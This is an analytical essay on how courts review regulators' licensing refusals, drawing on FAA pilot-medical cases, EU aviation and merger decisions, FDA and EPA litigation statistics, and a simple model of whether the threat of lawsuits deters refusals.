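The United States barred people who use insulin from flying aircraft in 1959. Their blood sugar can fall low enough to confuse them or knock them out. In 1996 the FAA began giving some of them third-class medical certificates, for private flying only. It did this through "special issuance", an exception that the Federal Air Surgeon, its chief doctor, can grant to a pilot who fails the ordinary medical rules but shows that he can fly safely. The NTSB has no authority over these exceptions, so a pilot who is refused one appeals directly to a federal appeals court.

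In 2013 the FAA asked the American Diabetes Association for a panel of experts to identify which insulin users might safely fly commercially. On April 9, 2015, the FAA rejected the panel's proposed protocol for lack of evidence, objecting that it would certify pilots whose blood sugar was outside the normal range at least 20% of the time. Twelve days later, the FAA changed its medical guide so that the protocol for private pilots covered every class of medical certificate.

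Friedman, a former American Airlines captain who already had a third-class certificate, applied for a first-class one the following week. The FAA asked for his blood-sugar results, including readings from a continuous glucose monitor, a device with a sensor under the skin, "if applicable". Friedman tested his blood with finger pricks instead. His doctors saw no medical need for the monitor, which was expensive. He pointed out that the FAA's published protocol did not ask for monitor readings. Two days later the FAA removed the protocol for commercial pilots from its guide.

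That autumn the FAA demanded 90 days of monitor readings and threatened to refuse the application unless he agreed to supply them. He didn't agree, but the deadline passed without a refusal. The FAA wrote that his application "remains under consideration" and issued him another third-class certificate.

Friedman sued anyway. The FAA replied that it had not made a final decision, the same argument that defeated the drug maker Nostrum. The D.C. Circuit rejected it in *Friedman v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2016). Judge Brown held that the agency had in effect refused, because it had set deadlines, let them pass and left Friedman in "administrative limbo", which he could escape only by accepting the requirement he wanted to challenge. Nostrum, by contrast, could have asked for a hearing and forced the FDA to issue a final order. The FAA had never explained why it needed the readings,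 so the court sent the case back to the agency for an explanation.

Two months later, the FAA gave its reasons in two short paragraphs. It wrote that studies showed finger-prick tests often missed episodes of low blood sugar, and that it needed the monitor to find them. It did not name the studies.

That was enough for the FAA to win Friedman's second lawsuit, *Friedman v. Federal Aviation Administration* (D.C. Cir. 2018). Judge Tatel found the studies in the administrative record, with help from the FAA's brief. None of them was about pilots, and the panel the FAA had asked for advice thought the monitor was inappropriate for these decisions. But an agency may prefer its own experts to other people's if their opinion is reasonable, so the court accepted the explanation that Friedman's first lawsuit had obtained.

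### Did the lawsuits change the policy?

In November 2019 the FAA opened commercial flying to insulin users. Its notice, *Special-Issuance Medical Certification* (2019), required at least six months of readings from a continuous glucose monitor, twice as long as the agency had demanded of Friedman. *Medical certification of pilots through the insulin-treated diabetes*, by Stanwyck, DeVoll and colleagues, reports that the agency issued 55 first- or second-class certificates and refused 22 in the first two years.

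Some evidence suggests that the lawsuits mattered. Before the notice came out, the Federal Air Surgeon described the new protocol in an October 7, 2019 court filing in a case brought by another insulin-treated pilot. KTVZ's *FAA to allow pilots with diabetes to fly commercial jets* reported the filing, and Niles's *FAA May Relax Diabetic Medical Restrictions* named the pilot as Mitchell. The trade magazine Flying credited that lawsuit with the FAA's change of policy. The American Diabetes Association (2019) singled out Friedman for thanks, though it described litigation as the last stage of a decade of meetings, expert advice and approaches to Congress.

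In its notice, the FAA attributed the change to expert medical advice, the record of about 500 insulin-treated private pilots, a 2015 study of accidents, the experience of Canada and Britain, and better monitors. It did not mention the lawsuits, but an agency has little reason to admit that a lawsuit influenced it, so the omission is weak evidence that they had no effect. However, the FAA had asked for the panel's advice two years before Friedman applied, and no court was forcing it to change, because it had won his second case.

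The lawsuits probably affected the timing more than the decision. In its 2017 letter, which it wrote because it had lost, the FAA committed itself to developing a framework for commercial pilots, and in 2018 the judges wrote that they had taken it "at its word". Mitchell's case then gave it an awkward choice between announcing the framework and explaining to a court why there wasn't one. Without either lawsuit, the FAA might well have taken a few more years, but better monitors and the Canadian example would have made the old ban increasingly hard to defend.

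The FAA has kept the requirement that Friedman fought. He is now a captain at a major US airline, according to AVweb's *Eric Friedman*. Insulin users still need a special issuance, although the FAA relaxed some of the blood-sugar limits in December 2025, according to the business aviation association NBAA (2025).

### When the reasons don't hold up

Michael Solondz, another airline pilot, took leave in 2018 or soon after because of anxiety. The first antidepressant he tried, which the FAA allows with a special issuance, made him dizzy. He did well on mirtazapine, which the FAA doesn't allow at all. The FAA refused him a medical certificate in 2021 and several times afterwards, mainly because mirtazapine makes many patients drowsy.

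Judge Pillard set aside the last refusal in the D.C. Circuit's *Solondz v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2025). Pilots on permitted antidepressants had to spend six months on a stable dose and then take detailed tests, which would show whether the drug was making a particular pilot drowsy. The FAA had not explained why that process would not work for mirtazapine. Two of the studies it cited had found that mirtazapine's effect on driving wore off after the first days or weeks.

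The FAA's other reasons kept changing. In one letter, it cited Solondz's irregular heartbeat from 2001, which had not stopped it from certifying him for the 16 years to 2020. In another, it cited malignant melanoma, although its file contained a report that he had never had it.

The court accepted that the FAA could ban some medicines outright, but wanted better reasons for a policy that the agency had adopted without public comment. It did not order the FAA to certify Solondz or to allow the drug. The D.C. Circuit (2022) had also sent back another pilot's medical refusal for a fuller explanation in *Erwin v. FAA*. According to Notice & Comment, *Solondz* suggests that arbitrary-and-capricious review "is not toothless". That seems fair, but the FAA could have avoided the loss with a short, consistent explanation, and it may still refuse Solondz again.

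### Heli-Flight and the European courts

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approves aircraft designs for the EU. Heli-Flight, a German company, wanted to fly a Robinson R66, an American helicopter that did not yet have European approval. Such an aircraft can sometimes fly under a special permit, but EASA must first approve the "flight conditions", the limits within which the aircraft can fly safely. EASA refused to approve them in January 2012.

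Heli-Flight first appealed to EASA's Board of Appeal, which at the time could use any power the agency had. The appeal was the company's only chance to have someone reconsider the engineering, and it failed. Heli-Flight then sued in the General Court, which applied the EU's manifest-error test and dismissed the case in 2014.

Heli-Flight appealed to the Court of Justice in *Heli-Flight v EASA* (2016), where one issue was whether the General Court should have gathered technical evidence on its own initiative. The Court dismissed the appeal, and in 2017 the two sides were still disputing EASA's legal costs. A judge who never calls an independent engineer will struggle to tell an obvious technical mistake from a cautious judgement, so the test protects EASA even more than its wording suggests.

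### Why manufacturers rarely sue over a refused design

Heli-Flight challenged a refusal to let it fly one helicopter. Refusal of a type certificate, the regulator's approval of a whole aircraft design, would matter most to a manufacturer. If any manufacturer has fought such a refusal to judgment, the case is obscure. Aviation manufacturers do go to court over other decisions. Dassault, the French aircraft maker, sued over the European Commission's decision to leave private jets off a list of environmentally sustainable investments, and won in June 2026, according to Just Helicopters. In the United States, Safe Extensions, which makes runway light fittings, won a case against the FAA in 2007 over a new product test because the agency had no evidence to support its reasoning.

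The main reason is that the FAA almost never needs to refuse a design formally. Early on, the manufacturer and the agency agree which safety rules apply, and the FAA writes special conditions for anything in the design that the rules didn't anticipate. When the two sides disagree about whether a part complies, the FAA opens an issue paper that records both positions and eventually a conclusion. The manufacturer then changes the part, runs more tests, or asks for an exemption. An application for a large airliner lasts five years, and a company that runs out of time can ask for more, though it may have to meet newer rules.

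By the time the FAA has to make a formal decision, it and the company have usually settled everything that could have led to a refusal. Until then, the company has no final decision to take to court. In 2021, for example, the FAA refused to let Boeing start an important stage of flight testing for its 777X because it wasn't satisfied with the data. Boeing kept working on the aircraft, and the FAA allowed the tests to begin in July 2024. In theory, Boeing could have argued, as Friedman did, that the delay amounted to a refusal. But the FAA was still asking for work that Boeing could do, and a lawsuit would not have produced the missing data.

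A manufacturer that did receive a formal refusal would also have weaker options for appeal than a pilot. The NTSB hears appeals from refused pilots and from holders of existing certificates, including type certificates, but not from manufacturers whose designs the FAA has turned down. Those manufacturers would have to go straight to an appeals court, where the judges would defer to the agency's engineers. Like a nuclear operator, an aircraft maker also needs the regulator to keep approving changes to its product for decades.

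### What a tribunal does to a regulator

Pilots can challenge the FAA before a tribunal, the NTSB, and in court, sometimes over the same illness, which makes the two easier to compare. If the NTSB had been able to decide whether Friedman could fly safely, he would have brought his doctors and the diabetes experts, who supported his application. He could also have pointed out that no insulin-treated private pilot had had a medically related accident. The FAA's doctors would have had to defend requiring a glucose monitor under cross-examination. A judge might still have sided with the FAA, but could also have decided that finger-prick results were enough.

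A regulator that faces a court has only to explain its doubts reasonably. One that faces a tribunal has to convince somebody else, and will sometimes have to license an applicant it still thinks is unsafe. The tribunal will correct more mistaken refusals, but it will also reverse some that were right. And the regulator will take much of the blame if the applicant then causes an accident. (The NTSB would at least have to investigate the crash.)

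The regulator keeps more control than this suggests because it usually writes the rules that the tribunal applies. Under the FAA's medical rules, anyone who uses insulin is disqualified, so the NTSB has nothing to decide and only the Federal Air Surgeon can make an exception. In the Fifth Circuit's *Cooper v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2011), a pilot disputed a diagnosis of bipolar disorder but admitted that he had diabetes, which he controlled with tablets. Both conditions were disqualifying, so he would not have qualified for an ordinary certificate even if he had disproved the bipolar diagnosis. A regulator can avoid tribunals by writing strict rules and deciding on exceptions itself, though it may then refuse some safe applicants.

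A tribunal also has to understand the evidence. After hearing a few witnesses, a judge can decide whether a pilot lied on a form. But it may take hundreds of engineers several years to determine whether a new airliner's flight-control software is safe, and a tribunal that reheard that question would need its own staff or end up deferring to the regulator's.

An emergency order lets the FAA ground a pilot or an airline immediately and prove its case within weeks. This removes a common objection to tribunals, that an unsafe operator can carry on while the lawyers argue. The five-day check matters because whoever is grounded suffers if the FAA turns out to be wrong.

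## How often do refused companies sue, and what does winning get them?

Refused companies seem to sue rarely, except in the e-cigarette industry. When companies or campaigners take American agencies to court, the agencies win roughly two cases in three. A company that wins usually gets a new decision from the same officials, which may well be another refusal. A company whose product is already on sale can do much better, because a court may let it keep selling during the lawsuit.

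### How many refusals reach a court

Most studies of judicial review start from court rulings, so they leave out every company that accepted its refusal. Measuring how often refused companies sue would require listing all the refusals and following each one until the company resubmitted, gave up or went to court. The figures below are much less complete than that in every industry.

The best figures are for American medicines. In 2014, FDA researchers led by Leonard Sacks published a study of 302 applications for new drugs submitted between 2000 and 2012. The agency approved 151 at the first attempt and another 71 after the companies resubmitted, typically with a delay of more than a year. The other 80 were still unapproved when the study ended.

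Very few of those companies can have sued the FDA and got a ruling. In *Ruling by Repute*, Guo (2019) found only 258 rulings on the merits of challenges to the FDA between 1972 and 2014, or about six a year. They covered many kinds of dispute, including one over mercury in fish and one over the drugs used in executions. Guo left out cases about employment, requests for government records and the agency's own enforcement actions.

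None of the four nuclear refusals described earlier (Byron, the Louisiana enrichment plant, Calvert Cliffs and Oklo) reached a court. Calculating a lawsuit rate for aviation would require knowing what each of the 22 insulin-treated pilots who were refused commercial medical certificates did next.

Dozens of e-cigarette manufacturers, by contrast, sued after the FDA refused more than a million flavoured products. Most were already selling the products, so a refusal threatened their existing income.

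### How often agencies win

Courts uphold about two-thirds of the agency actions they review, and the legal test they apply makes little difference, according to *What Do the Studies of Judicial Review of Agency Actions Mean?*, Pierce's comparison of ten studies. David Zaring, a law professor, combined his own sample with more than a dozen others to reach 5,081 cases, and found a rate of about 70% (Jotwell, a site where law professors review each other's work). *Chevron in the Circuit Courts*, by Kent Barnett and Christopher Walker, looked only at how agencies had interpreted statutes, and found that appeals courts upheld 71% of 1,558 interpretations between 2003 and 2013.

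Agencies' win rates vary widely around these averages. Guo found that courts upheld the FDA in 74% of its cases but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in only 55% of a sample of 402 cases. The FDA won 83% of the cases that involved a dispute about facts. That is probably the closest available figure for refusals on safety grounds, although it is based on only 86 rulings.

Guo attributes this partly to reputation. She scored how warmly judges wrote about each agency and found that an agency with better scores in one period tended to win more cases in the next, even after allowing for its earlier win rate. This is suggestive, but an agency that does careful work would earn both the praise and the later wins.

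The results also depend on the judges. Miles and Sunstein (2008), in *The Real World of Arbitrariness Review*, tested whether politics affected decisions under the arbitrary-and-capricious standard. In a later summary of the research, they wrote that Republican appointees were significantly more likely to strike down liberal agency decisions than conservative ones, and that Democratic appointees showed the reverse pattern. The pattern was strongest when presidents of the same party had appointed all the judges on a panel. R.J. Reynolds therefore had good reason to care which court heard its e-cigarette case.

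Sources disagree on whether agencies have done worse in court since *Loper Bright*, the 2024 ruling that ended judges' deference to agencies on the meaning of statutes. Goodwin and Holm's *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (2026) counted 91 lower-court cases from the first 14 months, in which courts accepted the agency's interpretation 52 times (57%). It compared this with rates above 70% under the old rule. Goodwin and Holm work for the Center for Progressive Reform, which favours strong regulation. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026), from the opposite political side, took the fall as a sign that the ruling was working. But a Justice Department lawyer quoted in Thomson Reuters' *Loper Bright Has Not Yet Led to an Anti-Reg Tsunami* said agencies' win rates had stayed "pretty consistent".

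Whether 57% is unusual depends on the baseline. It is ordinary compared with the win rate in Stiglitz's *Deference Realities* (2026), which used language models to find and classify about 28,000 federal rulings on agencies' interpretations of statutes, going back to 1875. Agencies won 58% of these cases in the appeals courts between 1920 and 2020, and their win rate barely changed after 1984, when the Supreme Court introduced the deference that *Loper Bright* abolished.

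Licensing regulators may have less to worry about in any case. Where the courts decided that Congress had meant to leave the agency some discretion, the agency won 16 of Goodwin and Holm's 18 cases. A statute that tells a regulator to license only what is "appropriate" for public health would probably fall into that group. (Goodwin and Holm counted a win whenever the court accepted the agency's reading of the law, even if it then struck down the rule for another reason.)

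### Why win rates mislead

Suppose a regulator issues 100 refusals and a court would uphold 95 of them. If all 100 companies sued, the regulator would win 95% of the cases. But lawyers advise most of them not to sue. If only the 20 with the best chances sue, including the five that would win, the regulator wins 15 of 20 cases, or 75%, even though its decisions are the same.

George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in 1984 that people settle or drop the clear cases, so the ones that reach judgment are close whatever the legal standard. Feller (2014), in *Litigation Against Administrative Agencies*, applied their model to lawsuits against agencies and considered whether criminal trials, in which the prosecutor picks the cases, might be a better comparison.

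Stiglitz thinks the selection of which disputes reach court matters less for agencies than for private disputes. An industry facing a rule that costs it over $100 million a year will sue even when it will probably lose, and an internal EPA audit found that opponents had challenged 80% of the agency's rules. This is a good argument about rules but a poor one about refusals, because a refused company can often get its licence by sending in more data, while an industry can't get rid of a finished rule that way. Refused companies therefore have more reason to be choosy about suing, and the cases that reach a judge are probably not typical of refusals.

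Agencies make choices too, such as how boldly to read a statute. Stiglitz uses a simple model in which boldness runs from 0 to 1. Each judge tolerates boldness up to some limit, and the agency doesn't know which judge it will get. If it wins, it gains in proportion to its boldness, and if it loses, it gains nothing. When the judges' limits are spread evenly along the scale, the agency does best by choosing 0.5, and it wins half its cases.

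Now suppose the law changes so that every judge has to tolerate 0.2 more than before. An agency that stayed at 0.5 would win 70% of its cases, but its best choice is now 0.6, where it wins 60%. Because the agency uses half of its new advantage to be bolder, someone who looked only at win rates would underestimate how much the law had changed.

A regulator that refused only hopeless applicants would win almost every lawsuit, so a near-perfect record might mean that it was too cautious to refuse anyone else. A regulator that sometimes loses may be refusing about as often as it should, or it may be making mistakes, and its win rate alone doesn't show which.

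### What a remand is worth

Winners normally get a remand, which sends the case back to the agency, rather than a licence. *Remand and Dialogue* (2021) describes a study of 342 immigration cases, in which appeals courts followed the remand rule just over 80% of the time. Some of the judges who didn't were worried about delay, and one court compared repeated remands to Zeno's paradox, in which an arrow never reaches its target. The worry is reasonable, since an asylum seeker named Negusie won a remand from the Supreme Court in 2009, and his case then spent more than 11 years at the agency before it returned to an appeals court.

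A court can reduce the delay by setting a deadline, asking the agency to report its new decision, or keeping the case so that the same judges hear any later challenge. A company that expects to win should ask for these, because otherwise the agency handles the application along with its other work. Glicksman and Hammond (2017), in *Agency Behavior and Discretion on Remand*, suspect that when a court sends a decision back, agencies have almost as much freedom as they had the first time, and that their speed depends partly on whether the president favors the likely result. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the EPA should have considered costs before it regulated toxic emissions from power plants. The agency reaffirmed its decision within a year, mostly using cost data it already had.

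*To the Chevron Station* (Schuck and Elliott, 1990) tests the common assumption that court rulings control what agencies do next. The figure usually quoted from this research is that agencies made major changes in 40% of the cases that courts sent back to them, which the blog Notice & Comment takes from a companion article. The cases date from the 1980s, and the blog's writer looked briefly for newer data without finding any. Sending cases back has achieved less in veterans' benefits, where decades of it have lengthened the process without raising the share of claims that the veterans' board grants.

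Combining these figures gives a very rough idea of a company's chances. If courts rule against agencies 30% of the time, and 40% of those rulings lead to a major change, about one lawsuit in eight produces one. For a factual dispute with the FDA, which loses only 17% of such cases, it would be about one in 15. These numbers mix different agencies and decades, and a major change needn't be a licence, but they fit the cases described earlier. Honeywell won and was refused again, Friedman won an explanation of the requirement he objected to, and Vanda, which did best of the three, won and got a second refusal followed by a hearing.

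### Stays, legal fees and damages

Juul, the e-cigarette maker, got far more from a temporary court order than most companies get from a judgment. The FDA refused its products on June 23, 2022, which would have taken them off the market. The D.C. Circuit suspended the refusal the next day. Less than two weeks later, the FDA itself put the refusal on hold, saying that some scientific issues needed more review, and it withdrew the refusal in 2024. In July 2025 it authorised Juul's tobacco and menthol products, which had been on sale the whole time. The court never decided whether the original refusal was lawful.

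To get a longer stay, a company normally has to show that it will probably win and that without one it would suffer harm that a later victory couldn't repair. Lost sales don't usually count as irreparable, since the loser of a lawsuit can pay for them. But American agencies don't pay damages for an unlawful refusal, so some judges have reasoned that the lost money is irreparable. This helps only companies that are already selling a product.

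Recovering legal fees is a smaller benefit of winning. Each side in an American lawsuit normally pays its own lawyers. Under the Equal Access to Justice Act, an agency must pay the winner's fees unless its position was "substantially justified", but a business generally qualifies only if it has no more than 500 employees and a net worth of no more than $7 million. Those limits exclude almost every company that could afford to develop a new drug or reactor. In England and in the EU courts, the loser usually pays at least part of the winner's costs.

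EU law does allow damages, and a court ruling in 2007 suggested they could be very large. In 2001 the European Commission blocked a merger between Schneider Electric and Legrand, two French makers of electrical equipment. Schneider had already bought Legrand's shares and had to arrange to sell them at a loss. The EU's lower court annulled the Commission's decision in 2002, partly because the Commission had never clearly told Schneider about one of its objections. Schneider then claimed about €1.7 billion, and in 2007 the same court agreed that the Commission should pay for two-thirds of the loss on the sale price.

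In 2009 the Court of Justice took away most of Schneider's award. It held that Schneider had caused the loss itself by going through with a sale it could still have cancelled. The company kept only its claim for the cost of taking part in the second merger review, which the lower court later set at €50,000. This was a competition case, but a refused drug company would face the same problem. It would have to show that the regulator seriously breached the law and that the breach caused its loss. Proving causation is very hard if the regulator might lawfully have refused anyway.

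### Who sues?

Vanda's 31 cases in about five years suggest a possible reason why some companies sue and others don't. A small company with a single product at stake could lose its whole business if refused, while a large one needs the regulator's goodwill for its other products. Nuclear operators and aircraft makers, which depend on the same officials for decades, do seem reluctant to sue.

Some large companies do sue agencies that will go on regulating them. Honeywell sued the NRC over an exemption, even though the NRC would still be regulating its plant afterwards. R.J. Reynolds and Altria, two of the biggest tobacco companies in the world, have both taken the FDA to court. Cary Coglianese, who studied lawsuits against the EPA in the 1990s, found that the organisations that dealt most closely with the agency also sued it most. EPA officials and their opponents treated lawsuits as a normal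 part of the job.

Most of the lawsuits against the EPA were about rules that affected whole industries, though. A trade association can file such a case, splitting the cost among its members and keeping any one of them from being blamed for suing. A refusal concerns one company, which normally has to bring its own case.

Suppose a lawsuit costs $1 million and has a one-in-eight chance of getting a drug approved. A company with nothing else before the regulator should sue if approval is worth more than $8 million. Now suppose a larger company has another drug under review that will earn $1 billion a year. If it thinks there is even a 10% chance that suing will delay that drug by a month, the expected cost of the lawsuit rises by more than $8 million. The delay could happen without any retaliation, because the officials who would review the second drug may be busy answering the lawsuit over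 the first.

By this reasoning, whether a company sues depends less on its size than on what else it needs from the regulator and whether it has a cheaper way to get its licence. The big tobacco companies had many products under FDA review, but the agency was refusing almost every flavoured one, so they had little goodwill to lose by suing.

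## Does the threat of a lawsuit make regulators refuse less often?

The threat of a lawsuit probably makes regulators refuse less often, but mainly in doubtful cases, and at least one regulator recovered within about ten years. Most of the evidence concerns rules and bans, where officials have to act to keep a product off the market. An American car-safety agency largely stopped writing rules after losing a series of court cases, and the EPA restricted no existing chemical for more than 20 years after judges threw out its asbestos ban. Licensing is different because an applicant can't sell a product until officials approve it.

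### When is a refusal worth a lawsuit?

Suppose Corran's reviewers estimate that its tablet has a probability p of causing serious harm. Let H be the harm that a refusal would avoid, and D the benefit that patients would lose. Officials who cared only about patients would refuse whenever p × H was greater than D.

Now suppose Corran might sue. Let s be the chance that it does, c the cost to the agency of defending the case, r the chance that the agency loses, and L the cost of losing, in reputation, staff time and control over the timetable. Officials who take this into account will refuse only if

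p × H > D + s × (c + r × L)

Suppose H is 100, D is 10, c is 5 and L is 20, all in the same arbitrary units. The company has an 80% chance of suing, and the agency has a 30% chance of losing. Without lawsuits, officials would refuse any drug with more than a 10% chance of causing the harm. The expected cost of the lawsuit is 0.8 × (5 + 0.3 × 20), or 8.8, which raises the threshold to 18.8%. Officials would now approve a drug with a 15% chance of harm even though they think it should be refused, which is a chilling effect. They would still refuse one with a 30% chance.

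A better administrative record lowers the threshold. If careful reasons cut the agency's chance of losing from 30% to 10%, the threshold falls to 15.6%. The agency saves 3.2 units per refusal, so the extra work is worth doing if it costs less than that. Even an agency that was certain to win would have a threshold of 14%, because it would still have to defend the case.

If the harm and the benefit were both ten times as large and the lawsuit cost the same, the threshold would rise only from 10% to 10.9%. In practice, a company with more at stake will spend more on lawyers, so the lawsuit would cost more too.

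Objectors who sue over approvals have the opposite effect, because approving a drug then also risks a lawsuit. If patients' groups were as likely to sue over an approval as Corran was over a refusal, and the two lawsuits were equally costly, the threats would cancel out and the threshold would return to 10%. If the objectors were half as likely to sue, it would be 14.4%. If only they could sue, it would drop to 1.2%, and officials would refuse drugs they thought patients needed. American courts turn away many objectors, but some can take part in nuclear licensing, which is how the League of Women Voters came to fight the Byron plant.

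The formula treats an official's trouble and a patient's injury as the same kind of harm. Real officials may fear a scandal over a dangerous drug far more than a lawsuit, in which case the threat of being sued would reduce refusals only slightly.

### The car-safety agency

In 1966 Congress set up the agency that became the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), mainly to write safety rules for new cars. According to *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (Mashaw and Harfst, 2017), it lost six of the ten court cases over its rules in its first decade, including one on anti-lock brakes and one on airbags and automatic seat belts. The judges wanted real-world evidence that the technology was practicable. NHTSA often had none, because it was trying to make carmakers adopt technology they weren't yet selling.

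Judges were much more accepting of NHTSA's recalls than of its rules. The agency could order a recall after showing that more than a trivial number of safety-related parts had failed, even if nobody had been hurt. Recalls rose from about 15 million vehicles in 1966–70 to more than 39 million in 1976–80, and by the mid-1980s the agency had mostly stopped writing rules. Mashaw and Harfst think this shift was bad for the public. In a 2008 survey, only 2.4% of accidents were attributed to vehicle failures. Recalls do nothing about the rest, whereas a rule requiring airbags protects people in crashes that drivers cause.

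NHTSA had other reasons to retreat. One of its defeats had left in force a rule that led carmakers to fit devices preventing a car from starting until everyone had buckled up. Drivers hated the devices, and in 1974 Congress banned the rule and gave itself a veto over some future rules. In the 1980s the Reagan administration wanted fewer regulations of every kind. Mashaw and Harfst describe the agency's quietest period, from about 1986 to 2002, as "massively over-determined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough. Testifying to a Senate subcommittee in 2013, Coglianese doubted that the data showed either a slowdown in rules or a surge in recalls.

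NHTSA went back to writing rules around 2000, mostly because Congress told it to. The new rules largely required technology that carmakers were already fitting or planning to fit, so the industry had no reason to sue. The agency's only defeat in this period came in a case brought by people who thought a rule was too weak. The number of rules and lawsuits would have made the agency look healthy, even though it was being cautious about what it required. A licensing regulator could be cautious in the same way, by approving products on conditions that applicants would have met anyway.

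A safety campaigner told Congress that, according to an industry executive, carmakers fought even minor proposals because regulators tied up in small things "never get to the big ones". The story is second-hand and comes from an opponent of the industry, but the tactic makes sense. The people who defend a lawsuit are often the ones who would write the next rule, so c includes the work they have to put off.

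### Asbestos

The EPA's record on chemicals looks like a stronger case. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the agency could ban a chemical already on the market only if it showed that the chemical posed an unreasonable risk and chose the least burdensome way to address that risk. The EPA began work on asbestos in 1979, reviewed more than 100 studies, and in 1989 banned almost all asbestos products.

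In October 1991 the Fifth Circuit threw out most of the EPA's asbestos ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. The judges wanted the agency to start with the mildest option, such as a warning label, and work out the costs and benefits of each step up to a ban. The EPA hadn't estimated the risks at intermediate levels of regulation because it believed that no exposure to asbestos was safe. OSHA had used similar reasoning in the benzene case and lost.

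The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the EPA had restricted five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals under this power, the last in 1990 (GAO 2005). GAO still counted five in *Chemical Regulation* (2013), though at the pace of the first 14 years or so, the EPA would have restricted about eight more by then.

The best direct testimony about a chilling effect comes from EPA staff. According to GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2006), they said the high legal standards for proving unreasonable risk had "generally discouraged" the agency from banning or restricting chemicals. They also said a company can document the cost of a ban more easily than the agency can document the benefits. This is good evidence, although officials who had done very little for 15 years had an obvious reason to blame the law.

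The staff complained much less about being sued, though, than about what they would have to prove. The EPA lacked basic information about many chemicals. In 1998 it examined 2,863 chemicals that companies made or imported in the largest quantities and found that 43% had no readily available data on any of six standard measures of toxicity and environmental fate. To make a company run tests, it had to write a separate rule, which could take two to ten years. Bergeson and Engler (2026) offer a simpler explanation in *TSCA Chemical Safety*, that the EPA had plenty of other work and existing chemicals were "simply not a priority".

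The EPA treated new chemicals very differently under the same statute. A company had to notify the agency 90 days before it started making a new chemical, and if information was lacking, the agency could restrict the chemical until it had enough to judge the risk. By 2005 the EPA had acted on more than 3,500 of the 32,000 new chemicals that companies had submitted, or about one in nine. It had restricted five of the roughly 62,000 chemicals already on sale when it began its reviews. Companies could sue over either kind of decision. The EPA was far more willing to act where the law let it do so before it had enough information to judge the risk, which suggests that the burden of proof mattered more than the prospect of a lawsuit itself.

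Later events support this. In 2016 Congress dropped the requirement to choose the least burdensome option, but the lawsuits continued. Opponents challenged three of the four main rules on how the EPA would use its new powers. According to GAO, they included environmental groups, which argued that the agency was leaving out uses it should assess. Even so, in 2024 the EPA banned chrysotile, the only form of asbestos that American companies were still importing.

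Officials learned from *Corrosion Proof Fittings* that r was close to 1 for any ban, and the 2016 amendments lowered it again. A regulator that refuses a licence normally starts with a much lower r, because the applicant carries the burden of proof.

### European mergers after 2002

Merger control in the European Union is closer to licensing. Companies above a certain size need the European Commission's permission before they can combine. The Commission checks each deal briefly and investigates in depth if it has serious doubts. But it must show that a merger would harm competition, and the merger can go ahead if the Commission misses its deadline.

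In 2001 the Commission prohibited five mergers, more than in any other year. In 2002 the EU's lower court annulled three prohibitions within a few months, including the Schneider decision that later led to the damages claim. According to WilmerHale's *After Three Losses, Super Mario Strikes Back*, these were the first prohibitions the court had annulled.

The Commission then almost stopped prohibiting mergers. Up to the end of 2001, companies notified 1,862 mergers and the Commission prohibited 18, or about one in 100. Over the next ten years, companies notified 3,001 and the Commission prohibited three (European Commission, 2025). This table, calculated from the same figures, shows how the in-depth investigations ended. The percentages are shares of the investigations opened in each period, and the outcomes don't add up exactly because some cases ran from one period into the next.

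| Period | In-depth investigations | Prohibited | Withdrawn by the companies | Approved with conditions | Approved outright |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–2001 | 114 | 18 (16%) | 20 (18%) | 55 (48%) | 20 (18%) |
| 2002–2011 | 89 | 3 (3%) | 16 (18%) | 39 (44%) | 31 (35%) |
| 2012–May 2025 | 101 | 12 (12%) | 20 (20%) | 57 (56%) | 14 (14%) |

After 2002, the share of mergers that companies withdrew stayed the same, while approvals without conditions doubled. So the Commission had become more lenient towards mergers that worried it enough to investigate, rather than just pressing companies in private to withdraw. But by the 2010s it was prohibiting mergers at nearly the old rate. After losing another case in 2017, over its refusal to let UPS buy the parcel company TNT, it prohibited three more mergers in 2019.

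Researchers disagree about how much the annulments contributed to the fall in prohibitions. The EU changed its merger law in 2004, adopting a new legal test, and the Commission appointed a chief economist. Duso, Gugler and Szücs (2012), in *An Empirical Assessment of the 2004 EU Merger Policy Reform*, say that the court defeats did not cause the reform, because the Commission had already proposed one in December 2001. Aktas, de Bodt and colleagues (2011) think the defeats hastened it, which is compatible with that view. But the reform can't explain why the Commission prohibited nothing in 2002 or 2003, before the new law took effect. Part of the fall was probably a return to normal after the exceptional total of 2001.

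Some of the missing prohibitions might have been mistakes. Duso and colleagues tried to measure the Commission's mistakes using share prices. Rival companies' shares should rise on news of a merger that will push up prices, because the rivals benefit too, and fall if the merger will create a tougher competitor. When British Airways and Iberia announced their merger in 2009, for example, Lufthansa outperformed the stock market by 6%. On the same day, Hewlett-Packard announced that it was buying 3Com, and its rival Cisco lost 2%.

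They applied this test to 368 mergers from 1990 to 2007. After the reform, the Commission interfered less often with mergers that investors expected to be good for competition, so some of its new leniency did no harm. But they criticized the move away from prohibitions. Before the reform, prohibitions had wiped out the rivals' expected gains and seemed to discourage other companies from proposing harmful mergers, while conditions attached to approvals had achieved much less. Share prices are a rough guide, since investors can misjudge a merger as easily as officials can.

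Mini's *EU Merger Policy after the 2004 Reform* found that the Commission kept challenging almost every merger that would create a near-monopoly and almost none in markets with many competitors, but became more lenient toward the mergers in between. Those mergers correspond to Corran's drugs with a 10% to 19% chance of harm, where fear of lawsuits would be expected to reduce refusals. However, a better understanding of the economics would also change decisions mainly in the hard cases.

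The judges themselves worried that lawsuits could deter regulators from refusing. Airtours, a British holiday company that had won one of the three annulments, renamed itself MyTravel and claimed £518 million for the takeover it had lost. The Court of First Instance rejected the claim in *MyTravel Group plc v Commission of the European Communities* (2008), reasoning that paying companies for ordinary errors of analysis would have an "inhibiting effect" on merger control. The formula shows why the fear is reasonable. If losing in court set Corran's regulator back 500 units instead of 20, it would never refuse a drug, however certain the harm. American agencies don't pay damages for an unlawful refusal, so they don't face the strongest deterrent to refusing.

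### Did rules really slow down?

Many American legal scholars believe that judicial review has made writing rules so slow and costly that agencies avoid doing it. They call this ossification, and they rely heavily on the history of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) argues that individual cases can't establish a general cause of delay, because uncertainty about policy or disagreement within the agency could produce the same delay.

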